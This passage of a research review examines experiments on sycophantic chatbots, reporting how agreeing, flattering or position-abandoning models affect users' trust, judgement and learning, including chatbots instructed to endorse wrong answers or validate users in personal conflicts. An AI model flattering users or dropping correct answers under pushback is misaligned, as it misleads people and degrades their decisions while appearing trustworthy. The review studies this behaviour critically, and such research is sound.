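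Some of the reported figures are inconsistent, which is another reason to repeat the experiment. The researchers call the 0.16 difference in perceived tone significant (p = .012), but given their standard errors, chance would produce a gap that large about 30% of the time. They report an average authenticity rating of 4.25 across all participants, but all four group averages are lower. They also say they measured reactance by adding up standardised scores. Such scores average zero, so 2.09 and 2.75 must come from another calculation, possibly one using only the anger questions, which averaged 2.40.

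Later research does not clearly confirm that tone matters. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports that a machine-like tone did not change the effects of sycophancy in experiments on personal conflicts.

### Whether participants changed their minds

Participants rated driverless cars before and after the conversation, on scales such as harmful to beneficial and foolish to wise. Most ratings stayed the same or moved by one point, and they did not change significantly overall. Among participants who started with a positive or negative view, Sun and Wang counted a view as reinforced if it stayed the same or became stronger.

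| Chatbot | Views reinforced | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, complimentary | 67.9% | 0.34 |
| Adaptive, neutral | 72.9% | 0.40 |
| Consistent, complimentary | 60.4% | 0.45 |
| Consistent, neutral | 57.1% | 0.45 |

The researchers take this as a sign that an adaptive chatbot with a neutral tone is the most effective at strengthening users' beliefs. But they counted unchanged views as "reinforced", which is misleading because most views did not change. The average change was smaller with the adaptive chatbots, so their higher rates of "reinforced" views may come mainly from people who kept their opinion. This would be unsurprising, since a chatbot that repeats your arguments gives you no reason to reconsider.

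Sun and Wang do not report a test of these differences. With about 56 people in each group, even the largest gap, between 72.9% and 57.1%, would fall just short of statistical significance. In one place they give the rate for the neutral, adaptive chatbot as 67.9%, which would narrow the gap. Repeated use is a stronger concern, because a chatbot that leaves someone's opinion unchanged in one conversation may also leave it unchanged over hundreds.

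### What participants wrote

At the end, participants wrote what they thought of the chatbot. Of those who had talked to the complimentary, adaptive version, 26 expressed scepticism, which would be nearly half if the four groups were equally large. A 24-year-old man found it "VERY disingenuous" and compared it to a "yes man", whom people tend not to take seriously. Ten people complained about the quality of its arguments. One woman noted that it agreed with everything she said but added little to support or counter it.

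Participants were more suspicious than older research on flattery would suggest, since people who receive compliments are usually less critical than onlookers. This may be because chatbots flatter more clumsily than people do. The questionnaire may also have made participants suspicious by asking whether the chatbot was insincere and whether it had changed its opinions to match theirs.

Some people with the neutral, adaptive chatbot thought they had won it over. A 26-year-old man noticed that it seemed to agree with him, but he didn't think it was programmed to, because he believed he was making good points. Another man said it was fine for an AI to adjust as long as the user had valid arguments. They reacted much like the persuaders who thought a person who gave in to them was intelligent. But the chatbot in this experiment would have agreed with the first man whether his points were good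 or bad.

Thirteen other participants liked a chatbot that disagreed politely, challenging them to consider other viewpoints while still acknowledging their own. A 46-year-old woman who used the complimentary, consistent version was glad that it validated her side and also offered different viewpoints to get her thinking.

The comments help explain how adaptation can seem authentic to one person and fake to another. They are weaker evidence about how common each reaction is, because Sun and Wang chose the quotations to illustrate themes. They warn that the quotations do not represent systematic differences between the groups.

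### Limits and proposals

Sun and Wang chose a topic less tied to political beliefs than many others, and they caution that people might react differently if the topic were more polarising. A user who sees her view as part of her identity might be more irritated by a balanced chatbot. Sun and Wang did not test a hostile tone, and their complimentary and neutral styles may have been more extreme than those of ordinary chatbots. Conversations also varied in length, so some participants had more chance than others to notice the chatbot's stance.

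Each participant also discussed only one topic, so nobody could see whether the chatbot came round to their view on one question after another.

The researchers propose, among other things, that a chatbot with a complimentary tone should keep a consistent position and present several perspectives, even when they contradict the user's. The authenticity ratings give this some support. But consistent chatbots produced more reactance, and without a comparison of trust ratings we don't know which effect would matter more to users.

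Another proposal is to let users control how sociable a chatbot is and how much it adapts to their opinions, though someone who enjoys agreement could choose to have it adapt more. Sun and Wang also suggest that chatbots could ask users to think of counter-arguments and that organisations could teach people to recognise how AI persuades them.

Their main proposal for calibrated trust is that a chatbot should clearly signal when it is adapting to the user. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a similar idea by comparing three kinds of label on a sycophantic chatbot with no label. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot, but not how much its advice influenced them.

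## Experiments on opinions and personal advice

Sun and Wang did not report how much people trusted each of their chatbots overall. Other researchers have reported overall trust, or something close to it, for chatbots that agreed or disagreed with users about politics, quarrels and everyday dilemmas. Users can't look up the right answer on these topics, so they have little to judge a chatbot by except how it treats them and how convincing it sounds.

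Most of these chatbots took a side in their first reply and kept to it. The experiments therefore show how agreement affects trust, but they give only indirect evidence of how trust changes when a chatbot drops a position the user has already read.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Myra Cheng and colleagues report three experiments on personal conflicts, involving 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own that resembled one of four examples, such as upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show without mentioning it. They then discussed their own conflict with a chatbot based on GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable,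 and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. They instructed both to be polite, respectful and empathic.

The researchers measured two kinds of trust on scales from 0 to 7. Performance trust, which is close to cognitive trust, covered how dependable, capable, consistent and meticulous the chatbot seemed. Moral trust included how truthful, genuine and considerate it seemed, so it overlaps with perceived authenticity. People rated the approving chatbot 0.43 points higher than the disapproving one on performance trust (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.62) and 0.45 points higher on moral trust (0.22 to 0.68). They were also more willing to use it again.

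The chatbot's approval also made participants rate themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and left them half a point less willing to apologise or make amends.

In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from a Reddit forum whose members vote on who is in the wrong. The members had blamed the person who posted in all four conflicts. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage, that his wife is pregnant. The sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of Christmas.

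The first of these experiments varied tone and stance separately. Each of its 804 participants read one reply, which either approved or disapproved of the person's behaviour in a machine-like or friendly tone. The table shows how much difference approval made in each tone, calculated from the estimates in an earlier version of the paper.

| Rating | Machine-like tone | Friendly tone |
|---|---|---|
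| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.09 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | −0.02 |
| Willingness to use again | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +2.00 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.55 |

Approval increased trust in the machine-like chatbot but barely changed trust in the friendly one. The evidence for this difference is strongest for moral trust, the only rating on which the effect of approval still differed significantly between the tones after Cheng and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes. The Decoder reported that tone did not change the effects of sycophancy, which is correct for people's view of the conflict but not for trust.

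Friendliness raised moral trust in the disapproving reply by 0.41 points but lowered it in the approving reply by about 0.22. Similarly, in Sun and Wang's experiment, compliments made the consistent chatbot seem more authentic and the adaptive one less so. This agreement makes it more likely that tone matters, although the replies in the friendliness experiment did not change position.

However, the friendly replies were also milder. The machine-like disapproving reply about the pregnancy called the man's actions "poorly thought out" and said such insensitivity might be why his sister-in-law wasn't close to the family. The friendly version said only that the announcement "might have felt a bit insensitive". People may have trusted the friendly critic more because it criticised them less.

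### Agreement compared with neutrality

Cheng and colleagues didn't test a neutral chatbot, because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell whether approval raised people's ratings of the chatbot or being told they had behaved badly lowered them.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues dealt with this problem by running each of the neutral chatbot's replies through the model a second time to remove validating language. In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with either this chatbot or an agreeing one. The agreeing chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher on emotional support, such as understanding and care, and 0.73 higher on esteem support, which includes validation. On practical advice and new perspectives, it scored only 0.07 higher, a difference that chance could explain.

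These questions didn't mention trust, but the ones about support are closer to affective trust, and the one about advice is closer to cognitive trust. Agreement therefore seems to raise affective trust much more than cognitive trust when the alternative is a neutral chatbot. If so, people in Cheng's experiments may have given the approving chatbot higher performance trust than the other chatbot partly because disapproval lowered their trust in the other one.

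The same team also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about possibly unwise things they were considering, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the agreeing chatbot felt slightly more understood by it as the weeks passed, and the increase was steeper than with the neutral chatbot. Earlier research on ingratiation at work gave reason to expect that they would instead grow suspicious of constant agreement. They still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but their preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than in the neutral group.

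Three weeks may be too short for people to become suspicious of the chatbot. It also agreed with them from the start and kept no memory of earlier conversations, so they never saw it change its position.

The researchers had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeing, one neutral and one challenging, and asked which they would most like to continue with. The agreeing chatbot got 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

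### Political views and the appearance of bias

People discussing politics judged a chatbot less favorably when it challenged them. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o, as Hedrih (2026) describes in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, and another with one instructed to question their views and open them up to other perspectives. A third group used the ordinary chatbot, and a fourth chatted about owning dogs and cats.

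The second experiment had 1,019 participants, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans for both experiments.

People preferred the agreeing chatbots to the disagreeing ones. They also considered the disagreeing chatbots highly biased and the agreeing ones unbiased, even though the agreeing ones had instructions to take the user's side. People evidently recognised a slant against their own view much more easily than one in its favour. These judgements of bias are the closest the experiments come to measuring cognitive trust, since few people would rely on a source they think is slanted.

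Some of this may be reasonable. Gentzkow and Shapiro argue that someone who is already confident of a view should expect a well-informed source to share it. But supporters and opponents of gun control would then each judge the chatbot that agrees with them to be well-informed. Since the two chatbots argue for opposite conclusions, these judgements can't all be a good guide to which source is reliable.

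In the third experiment, 1,183 people talked to GPT-5, Claude or Gemini. The researchers divided the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots into versions that supplied facts and versions that only validated or disagreed. People enjoyed the agreeing chatbot mainly because it validated them, but their views became more extreme and more certain mainly because of one-sided facts.

The results on perceived bias were different for personal conflicts. In Cheng's experiments, people who had talked to the approving chatbot and people who had talked to the disapproving one were about equally likely to describe it in words such as "objective" or "fair". This may be because most people can imagine having been wrong in a quarrel, so a critical reply doesn't necessarily seem unfair. In a political argument, people often expect the other side to be biased, and they may see a chatbot that raises the other side's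 points as part of that side.

### A chatbot that holds its position

Naveed and Fain's experiment comes closer to testing changes of position, because they instructed their chatbots how to respond to pushback. They had 200 people discuss three proposals with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. They randomly assigned each person one of four versions of the chatbot to use in all three discussions.

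The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, point out flaws in the user's reasoning and keep its position unless the user gave a genuine reason to change. A mildly sycophantic version was told to treat pushback as a strong signal to move towards the user's view, and a strongly sycophantic one was told to back down and assume the user knew better. The fourth version was the ordinary model without special instructions.

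After each discussion, people rated on a five-point scale how much they had "trusted the information and reasoning provided". The objective version averaged 3.73 and the ordinary model 4.26. After Naveed and Fain adjusted for the topic and for people's initial opinion, confidence and familiarity with the topic, the gap was 0.52 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). People also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than each of the other three. The gap in respect was the largest, with the objective version scoring 0.78 points lower than the ordinary model.

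Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary model on any of these ratings. One likely reason is that the ordinary model was already very agreeable. In three standard tests where 50% would be neutral, it chose the answer that matched the user's stated view 72 to 80% of the time. Its average trust rating was also 4.26 out of 5, which left little room for a higher score. Each group had only about 50 people, so the experiment could have missed a small gain.

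#### Whether the trust was deserved

Naveed and Fain tested all four versions on published benchmarks because nobody can say which was right about the four-day week. In one, a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer to a factual question. In another, the model was given each side's account of the same conflict and could tell both people they were not at fault.

| Version | Right answer after repeated pushback | Cleared both sides of a conflict | Accepted the user's framing | General knowledge without pushback |
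|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 19.4% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Ordinary model | 59.6% | 24.6% | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 40.7% | 58.8% | 53.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 62.7% | 71.6% | 53.6% |

The last column shows that the versions had about the same level of knowledge, but they differed in how often they changed their answers when a user disagreed. The strongly sycophantic version had changed its answer on about 86% of questions by the end of the first two turns, compared with 29% for the objective version.

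People's trust ratings did not follow this difference in reliability. They trusted the most reliable version less than the ordinary model, but their trust in the version that nearly always gave in was not significantly lower than their trust in the ordinary model. Their trust was poorly calibrated, but that doesn't mean they knowingly preferred wrong answers. They discussed policies and never saw the factual tests, so they had no chance to learn which version would give up a correct answer.

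In a second experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, one about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions of the chatbot. People with the objective version added more to their drafts than those with the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

#### What people may have disliked

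The objective version's refusal to yield may not be the only reason people trusted it less. It was also instructed to correct people directly, admit uncertainty often and avoid unnecessary praise, while the sycophantic versions were instructed to be warm and reassuring. Naveed and Fain say they cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of tone. People may have trusted the objective version less because it sounded curt, criticised their reasoning or admitted that it was unsure.

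It is also unclear how often people saw any version keep or change its position. The average discussion had only 3.4 exchanges, and someone whose chatbot agreed from the start had little to push back against. The four personalities had different rules about pushback, so their ratings are better evidence on the question than a comparison of agreeing and disagreeing chatbots, but they don't isolate the effect of a chatbot changing its position.

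The objective version made more people doubt themselves. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary model, although the average change in confidence did not differ significantly between versions. People may reasonably doubt themselves when an honest adviser holds its position, but the doubt may be unpleasant enough to lower trust.

### Mild and exaggerated agreement

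The experiments so far mostly compare a chatbot that agrees with one that doesn't. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) varied the amount of agreement across five levels. In the study, 501 people read about personal conflicts and 502 about conflicts at work, and they rated written replies to the user in each conflict. Replies at the first level criticised the user's perspective, those at the second were neutral, and those at the third were polite and mildly warm and offered limited support. Replies at the fourth level praised the user and took their side, and those at the fifth effusively glorified their perspective.

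Trust, measured by how trustworthy, honest and reliable the assistant seemed, was higher for the neutral or mildly supportive reply than for the critical one, then fell as the replies became sycophantic. Perceived competence followed the same pattern. The fall was clearest for conflicts at work and about tasks, and somewhat weaker for some of the personal conflicts.

People also usually rated the mildly supportive replies as the warmest. On personal relationships, however, warmth ratings rose again for the most flattering replies. Someone hurt by a friend may find extravagant support comforting. Readers in the study by Rehani and colleagues also associated sycophancy with empathy.

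This curve can explain why Cheng and colleagues found that approval raised trust. Their disapproving chatbot resembles Yu and Rau's critical level, and their approving replies were fairly restrained. For example, the machine-like approving reply assured the man at Christmas that he should not feel guilty for celebrating his news, but did not call him a wonderful person. Both studies found more trust after moderate support than after criticism, but only Yu and Rau also tested gushing praise.

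It is harder to explain why Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic chatbot did not lose trust. The table compares the designs.

| Experiment | What people did | Alternative to agreement | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, replies | Read a reply to a stranger's conflict | Disapproval | Varied separately in one of two experiments |
| Cheng and colleagues, chat | Discussed their own conflict | Disapproval | Same instructions |
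| Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues | Discussed their own situation | Neutrality, sometimes challenge | Same instructions |
| Rathje and colleagues | Discussed their political views | Challenge or an ordinary chatbot | Not separated from agreement |
| Naveed and Fain | Discussed their views on policy | Firmness or an ordinary chatbot | Warmer in the sycophantic versions |
| Yu and Rau | Read replies to described conflicts | Criticism or neutrality | Warmer and more flattering at each level |

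Naveed and Fain's participants were defending their own opinions, whereas Yu and Rau's were only reading, and onlookers tend to notice flattery sooner. Yu and Rau's participants also rated a series of replies, which made the exaggerated ones easy to spot. The questionnaire asked them whether the assistant was siding with them just to please them, and that question could have made unsuspecting people suspicious.

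The difference could also come from praise instead of agreement. Yu and Rau's highest level combined complete agreement with flattery and deference, so we can't tell which of these lowered trust. Naveed and Fain's strongly sycophantic chatbot had instructions to validate people and never contradict them, but not to glorify them. People might trust a chatbot less when it gushes, even if they would accept the same amount of agreement in plainer language. Cheng's first reading experiment fits this explanation, since approval raised trust only when the replies had a machine-like tone.

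In Cheng's reading experiments, where people imagined themselves in a stranger's conflict, approval made them feel more in the right by about 1.5 to 2 points on average. The increase was one point for people who chatted about their own conflict. People know more about their own quarrels and have usually made up their minds already, so a chatbot's verdict should affect them less. The gains in trust were more similar, at 0.43 to 0.45 points in the chat and 0.47 to 0.68 for machine-like written replies. The chat differed from the reading experiments in two ways, because people had a conversation and discussed their own conflicts, so we can't say which difference reduced the effect on their judgement.

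The live chatbot was instructed to be empathic, yet approval still increased trust in it, while approval made almost no difference to trust in the friendly written replies. Being told over eight rounds that you behaved badly, even politely, may reduce trust more than reading one gentle paragraph about someone else's Christmas.

### When lower trust does not reduce influence

People can trust a chatbot less than a person and still be swayed by it. In Cheng's second reading experiment, 801 people read machine-like replies, all written by AI. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. Participants trusted the supposed human more, by 0.56 points for performance and 1.09 for moral trust. But approval made both groups feel more in the right, and less willing to make amends, by about the same amount.

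*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning would protect people from sycophantic AI. In the experiment, 2,610 people discussed a conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to approve of their behaviour. Three groups saw a banner above the conversation throughout, and a fourth saw none. The first group's banner said only that the chatbot was AI and not human. The second group's warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third group's gave the same warning and added a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

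Stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. The two fuller warnings had small effects, reducing moral trust by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations and performance trust by 0.11 each. If ratings follow a bell curve, about 43% of people who saw the first fuller warning would still give the chatbot more moral trust than the average person who saw no warning.

None of the warnings significantly reduced people's belief that they were in the right or increased their willingness to make amends. But the contrast with trust is less sharp than the paper's title suggests, because the fuller warnings lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, almost as much as they lowered performance trust. The confidence intervals run from a reduction of about 0.2 to an increase of 0.02 or 0.03, so a small protective effect remains possible. The evidence against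 a benefit is stronger for willingness to make amends, at least with the longest warning, where the interval rules out an improvement of more than 0.09.

The researchers suggest that a warning changes people's considered opinion of a chatbot but not how it makes them feel. The labels did not make people feel less understood, validated or cared for, which fits the earlier finding that flattery can work on people who consciously discount it. People may also accept that a chatbot misleads users in general but doubt that it is misleading them personally.

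Another, simpler reason may be that the labels lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by only 0.11 standard deviations. Cheng and colleagues found that approval influenced people more when they thought the adviser was objective, so a warning might help by making the chatbot seem less objective. But a drop this small is unlikely to change people's judgement much. A warning that appeared when the chatbot dropped an objection, and showed the user its earlier answer, would give them something more specific to doubt. The experiment tested only general banners, and its chatbot approved of people from the start.

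## Experiments in which there is a right answer

When a chatbot agrees with a user who is wrong about a fact, the user may discover the error and trust the chatbot less. This risk does not arise in the same way when a chatbot sides with someone in a quarrel. The error will reduce trust only if the user notices it and blames the chatbot for it, and people in these experiments often did neither.

### A chatbot that endorsed every guess

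Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used the standard ChatGPT, and half used a custom version that Carro had instructed to agree with whatever the user believed. Each person guessed an answer, consulted the chatbot and then gave a final answer. They had to use the chatbot for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

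In the group with the ordinary chatbot, 47 of 50 people consulted it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 in the group with the agreeable one. Carro describes this as trusting the model 94% and 58% "of the time", but the figures are percentages of people, so someone who followed the agreeable chatbot twice and skipped it once is not counted in the 58%.

The figure of 58% may also overstate how far people relied on the agreeable chatbot. People who kept their guess after the chatbot endorsed it counted as following its answer, even though they would have given the same answer had they ignored it. Some of the people who followed it didn't trust it. Carro told half of each group the right answer after each question, but not the other half. Of the 16 people who followed the agreeable chatbot throughout without being told the answers, 15 said that its responses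 were not reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them.

Carro also measured trust in language models with a questionnaire before and after the task. Trust rose among people who used the ordinary chatbot and fell among those who used the agreeable one, though by no more than one point on any question's five-point scale. The fall was clear among people who learned the right answers (p = .0016), but chance could explain it among those who did not (p = .26). Carro concludes that people distrust sycophancy even when they can't confirm that it misled them, a conclusion that the written comments support better than the ratings do.

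This chatbot's habit of agreeing was unusually easy to notice. Carro calls its agreement "highly exaggerated" and says that people may have disliked its tone as much as its substance. The questions made the habit even more obvious, because someone who picks a month at random knows that they have a one-in-twelve chance of being right, so warm confirmation is suspicious even if they don't know the answer. Many participants thought the experience was abnormal and blamed the custom chatbot or the prompt that Carro had given them. Carro also excluded 70 of the 170 participants, some for not following instructions and others because their agreeable chatbot had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. Everyone left in the agreeable chatbot's group had therefore used a chatbot that always agreed with them, which real chatbots don't do.

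### Novices who did not notice

People are less likely to be suspicious when they believe their own mistake. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) studied 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to repair two programs, one that predicted income and one that predicted wine quality, each with four planted errors. Students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to fix the program with a chatbot's help. They used a sycophantic chatbot for one program and a corrective one for the other, and nobody told them that the two differed.

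Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. A separate model, which had the list of planted errors, read each message and identified any misconception in it. For example, a student might ask how to fix underfitting (when a program has learned too little from its data) although the program had actually learned the data too closely. Both chatbots received this information, but only the sycophantic one had instructions to go along with the student. The corrective chatbot was therefore better at spotting mistakes than an ordinary one would be, which probably widened the gap between the two chatbots.

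Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot. With the sycophantic one they achieved 5%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. They relied on both chatbots to a similar extent and brought similar numbers of misconceptions to each. But they spent 47% of their time with the sycophantic chatbot acting on a mistaken idea that it had confirmed, compared with 3% with the corrective one.

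Yet the students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews, only seven of the 24 described a difference related to agreement. Five mentioned other differences, such as formatting or tone, and 12 had noticed none. With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in ratings, but it should have detected a large loss of trust in the sycophantic chatbot.

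The students could rerun the program to see how well it performed, and they rated their improvement lower after using the sycophantic chatbot. But several blamed themselves, including one who thought they had done worse with that chatbot because they asked poor questions. The same student said of chatbots in general that "the agreement makes me take things with a grain of salt". Knowing about sycophancy evidently did not help this student recognise it while struggling with a hard problem.

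Another student insisted that the income program was not overfitting. The corrective chatbot correctly told the student directly that it was. The student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot low on reliability, explaining that it had pointed out a problem that probably didn't exist. A chatbot with a consistent stance can lose cognitive trust by correcting a user who never learns that the correction was right.

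#### Small differences across many decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had far more participants and tested less extreme behaviour. Each participant used both the ordinary chatbot and a more sycophantic version, on different tasks, without knowing how they differed. The share of points that supported the participant's leaning was 62% with the ordinary chatbot and 77% with the sycophantic version.

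People rated the more sycophantic version as slightly less useful (by 0.07 points on a five-point scale) and slightly less enjoyable (by 0.03). They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, though chance could explain that difference. The ratings cover all 30 tasks, only seven of which the researchers class as having an objectively correct answer, and usefulness is not quite the same as trust. But the results give no sign that people value extra agreement when the alternative is an ordinary chatbot that already agrees a lot.

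The chatbot's knowledge mattered more to participants than its sycophancy. They rated OpenAI's GPT-5.2 0.18 points more useful than the older GPT-4o, more than twice the difference between the ordinary and sycophantic versions.

The more sycophantic version seems to have reduced people's errors on the objective tasks less than the ordinary one did, although the difference was not significant in every analysis. It still made people more certain of their choices, as did the confirming chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's rule-discovery game. A user's growing confidence is therefore poor evidence that a chatbot has helped.

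People did not trust the more agreeable chatbot more, or find it more useful, in any of these three experiments. Approval did raise trust in the experiments on quarrels, but there the alternative was a chatbot that told people they had behaved badly, while here it was one that gave them better information. Even so, only Carro's participants, whose chatbot flattered them most crudely, rated the agreeable chatbot much lower.

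### What feedback changes

Students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues followed an assistant that had always been wrong as readily as one that had always been right, unless they learned the correct answers. In the version with feedback, 123 students found out after each of five conversations whether they had ended up with the right answer. The table shows how their trust changed, measured by the share who switched to the assistant's answer when it disagreed with them.

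| Assistant's record | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Last conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

The assistant that was always wrong lost influence over the first four conversations. It then persuaded more students in the last conversation than it had in the first, when they knew nothing about it. But the last conversation was about a question each student had felt unsure about, with an average confidence of 21%, while the first four were about questions they had felt very sure about, with an average confidence of 91%. The increase therefore doesn't necessarily mean that students had forgotten what they had learned about the assistant.

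Students who are unsure might change their answer whatever the assistant says. Jones and colleagues estimate how often this would happen as

(1 − c) / 2

where c is the student's confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. A student with no confidence at all would switch half the time, and a completely certain one never would. For the last question this comes to about 40%, so the unreliable assistant's 61% is some 21 points above what one would expect anyway. The same formula gives less than 5% for the earlier questions, which puts the 35% in the fourth conversation about 30 points above expectation. By this measure the assistant had no more influence in the last conversation than in the fourth, and probably less.

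The early percentages are also rough. The group had 37 students, and the assistant disagreed with them in only half of the first four conversations, so each percentage is based on about 18 people. In the last conversation, the researchers had the assistant oppose every student, whether or not the student's answer was correct. The assistant was therefore right for about half of the students, so following it was not always a mistake.

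Feedback also mattered in the later test that used the correct answers students felt surest of. When students received feedback, the assistant with a perfect record talked 67% of them out of the right answer. The assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 21%, which was not significantly more than the roughly 3% the formula predicts. Feedback can therefore protect people well, but it did so only when they also had a firm belief of their own.

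Even students who had feedback relied on an assistant they didn't much trust. In the first of these experiments, they rated whether they would follow the assistant's advice in a real situation, giving the one that was always wrong 2.5 out of 7 and the one that was always right 4.1. Yet most of them had just followed the wrong assistant's advice. This isn't necessarily irrational, since a person with no idea of the answer may prefer a doubtful suggestion to none.

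Reliance also started high. In the last of the four experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with in the first conversation, before it had a track record, while human advisers persuaded 50%. After four correct answers in a row, GPT-5's figure rose only to 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. The main effect of feedback was to lower trust in bad advisers. People seem willing to rely on a chatbot for factual questions even if it hasn't first agreed with them, at least when it argues its case fluently.

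#### Resisting an error without blaming the adviser

Without feedback, students could still sometimes tell that the assistant was wrong. In the third experiment, when the assistant disagreed with them on the early questions, which they felt sure about, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones. But the students who had resisted false answers relied on the assistant just as much in the final conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

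A user who catches a sycophantic chatbot in one mistake may likewise reject that answer, treat it as an isolated error and trust the next answer as much as before.

Flattery may make an assistant more persuasive. Across the four experiments, the odds that the assistant would win over a student who disagreed were about one and a half times as high when it flattered the student, and about two and a half times as high when it did so in its first message. Jones and colleagues did not assign flattery at random, so the assistant may have flattered students who already seemed ready to agree. They adjusted for the length of the student's first message and whether it expressed disagreement, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The assistant was arguing against these students' answers, so it combined flattery with a firm stance, much like Sun and Wang's complimentary, consistent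 chatbot.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Most people who consult a chatbot don't find out afterwards whether it was right. They have to judge it by something else, and the easiest thing to check is whether it agrees with them. According to Jones and colleagues, Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) found that people without feedback could still tell good advisers from bad ones to some extent by trusting those who confidently agreed with them.

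This works when people are usually right, as in the earlier example of a good source that is right 90% of the time and a poor one that is right 60% of the time. The table extends that example to users who are right less often, on questions with two possible answers. The last column shows how often a chatbot that always agrees would be right.

| User is right | Good source agrees | Poor source agrees | Always-agreeing chatbot is right |
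|---|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 66% | 54% | 70% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% of the time | 34% | 46% | 30% |

If users judge sources by how often the sources agree with them, those who are right half the time learn nothing about which source is better, and those who are usually wrong come to prefer the worse one. People are most likely to fall into these two groups on tricky questions, which are also the questions they most need help with.

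In every row, the always-agreeing chatbot scores higher on this test than the good source because it agrees with the user 100% of the time, even though it is never more accurate than the user. A user who has no feedback and isn't suspicious would rank it first.

The table also helps to explain why students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues did so badly without feedback. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each student had answered half of them correctly, and had the assistant agree with the student on half of them however accurate it was, so counting agreements could not have helped. They mention this as a possible reason why their results differ from Pescetelli and Yeung's. In ordinary use, agreement might help people recognise a good chatbot, as long as it forms its answers independently of theirs.

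People can't reliably judge whether they are right by how sure they feel. Answers that students gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong 45% of the time. The researchers had picked questions that mislead people, so the figure would be lower for everyday questions, but the students had no way of knowing that their confidence was misplaced. Similarly, the novices whom Bo and colleagues studied brought mistaken ideas to the sycophantic chatbot, and its agreement gave them no reason to rate it below the one that corrected them.

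### When a chatbot contradicts itself

When a chatbot contradicts itself, users can tell that at least one of its statements is wrong, even if they don't know the right answer. A chatbot that reverses its position contradicts its earlier answer, so research on contradictions gives some indication of how reversals affect reliance.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers. Participants read a response to each question from an invented assistant called Theta, which was right half the time, and then gave their own answer. They received no feedback. Some responses included an explanation, and a few of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's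 population as about 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half.

People agreed with the wrong answer 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. The contradiction therefore seems to have cancelled the explanation's persuasive effect, but most people still agreed with an answer that the explanation itself had refuted. Some may not have done the sum or may have read only the first sentence.

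The contradictions occurred naturally in text that ChatGPT had written, and only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained one. The difference could therefore partly reflect those three questions, where the wrong answer may have been less believable to begin with.

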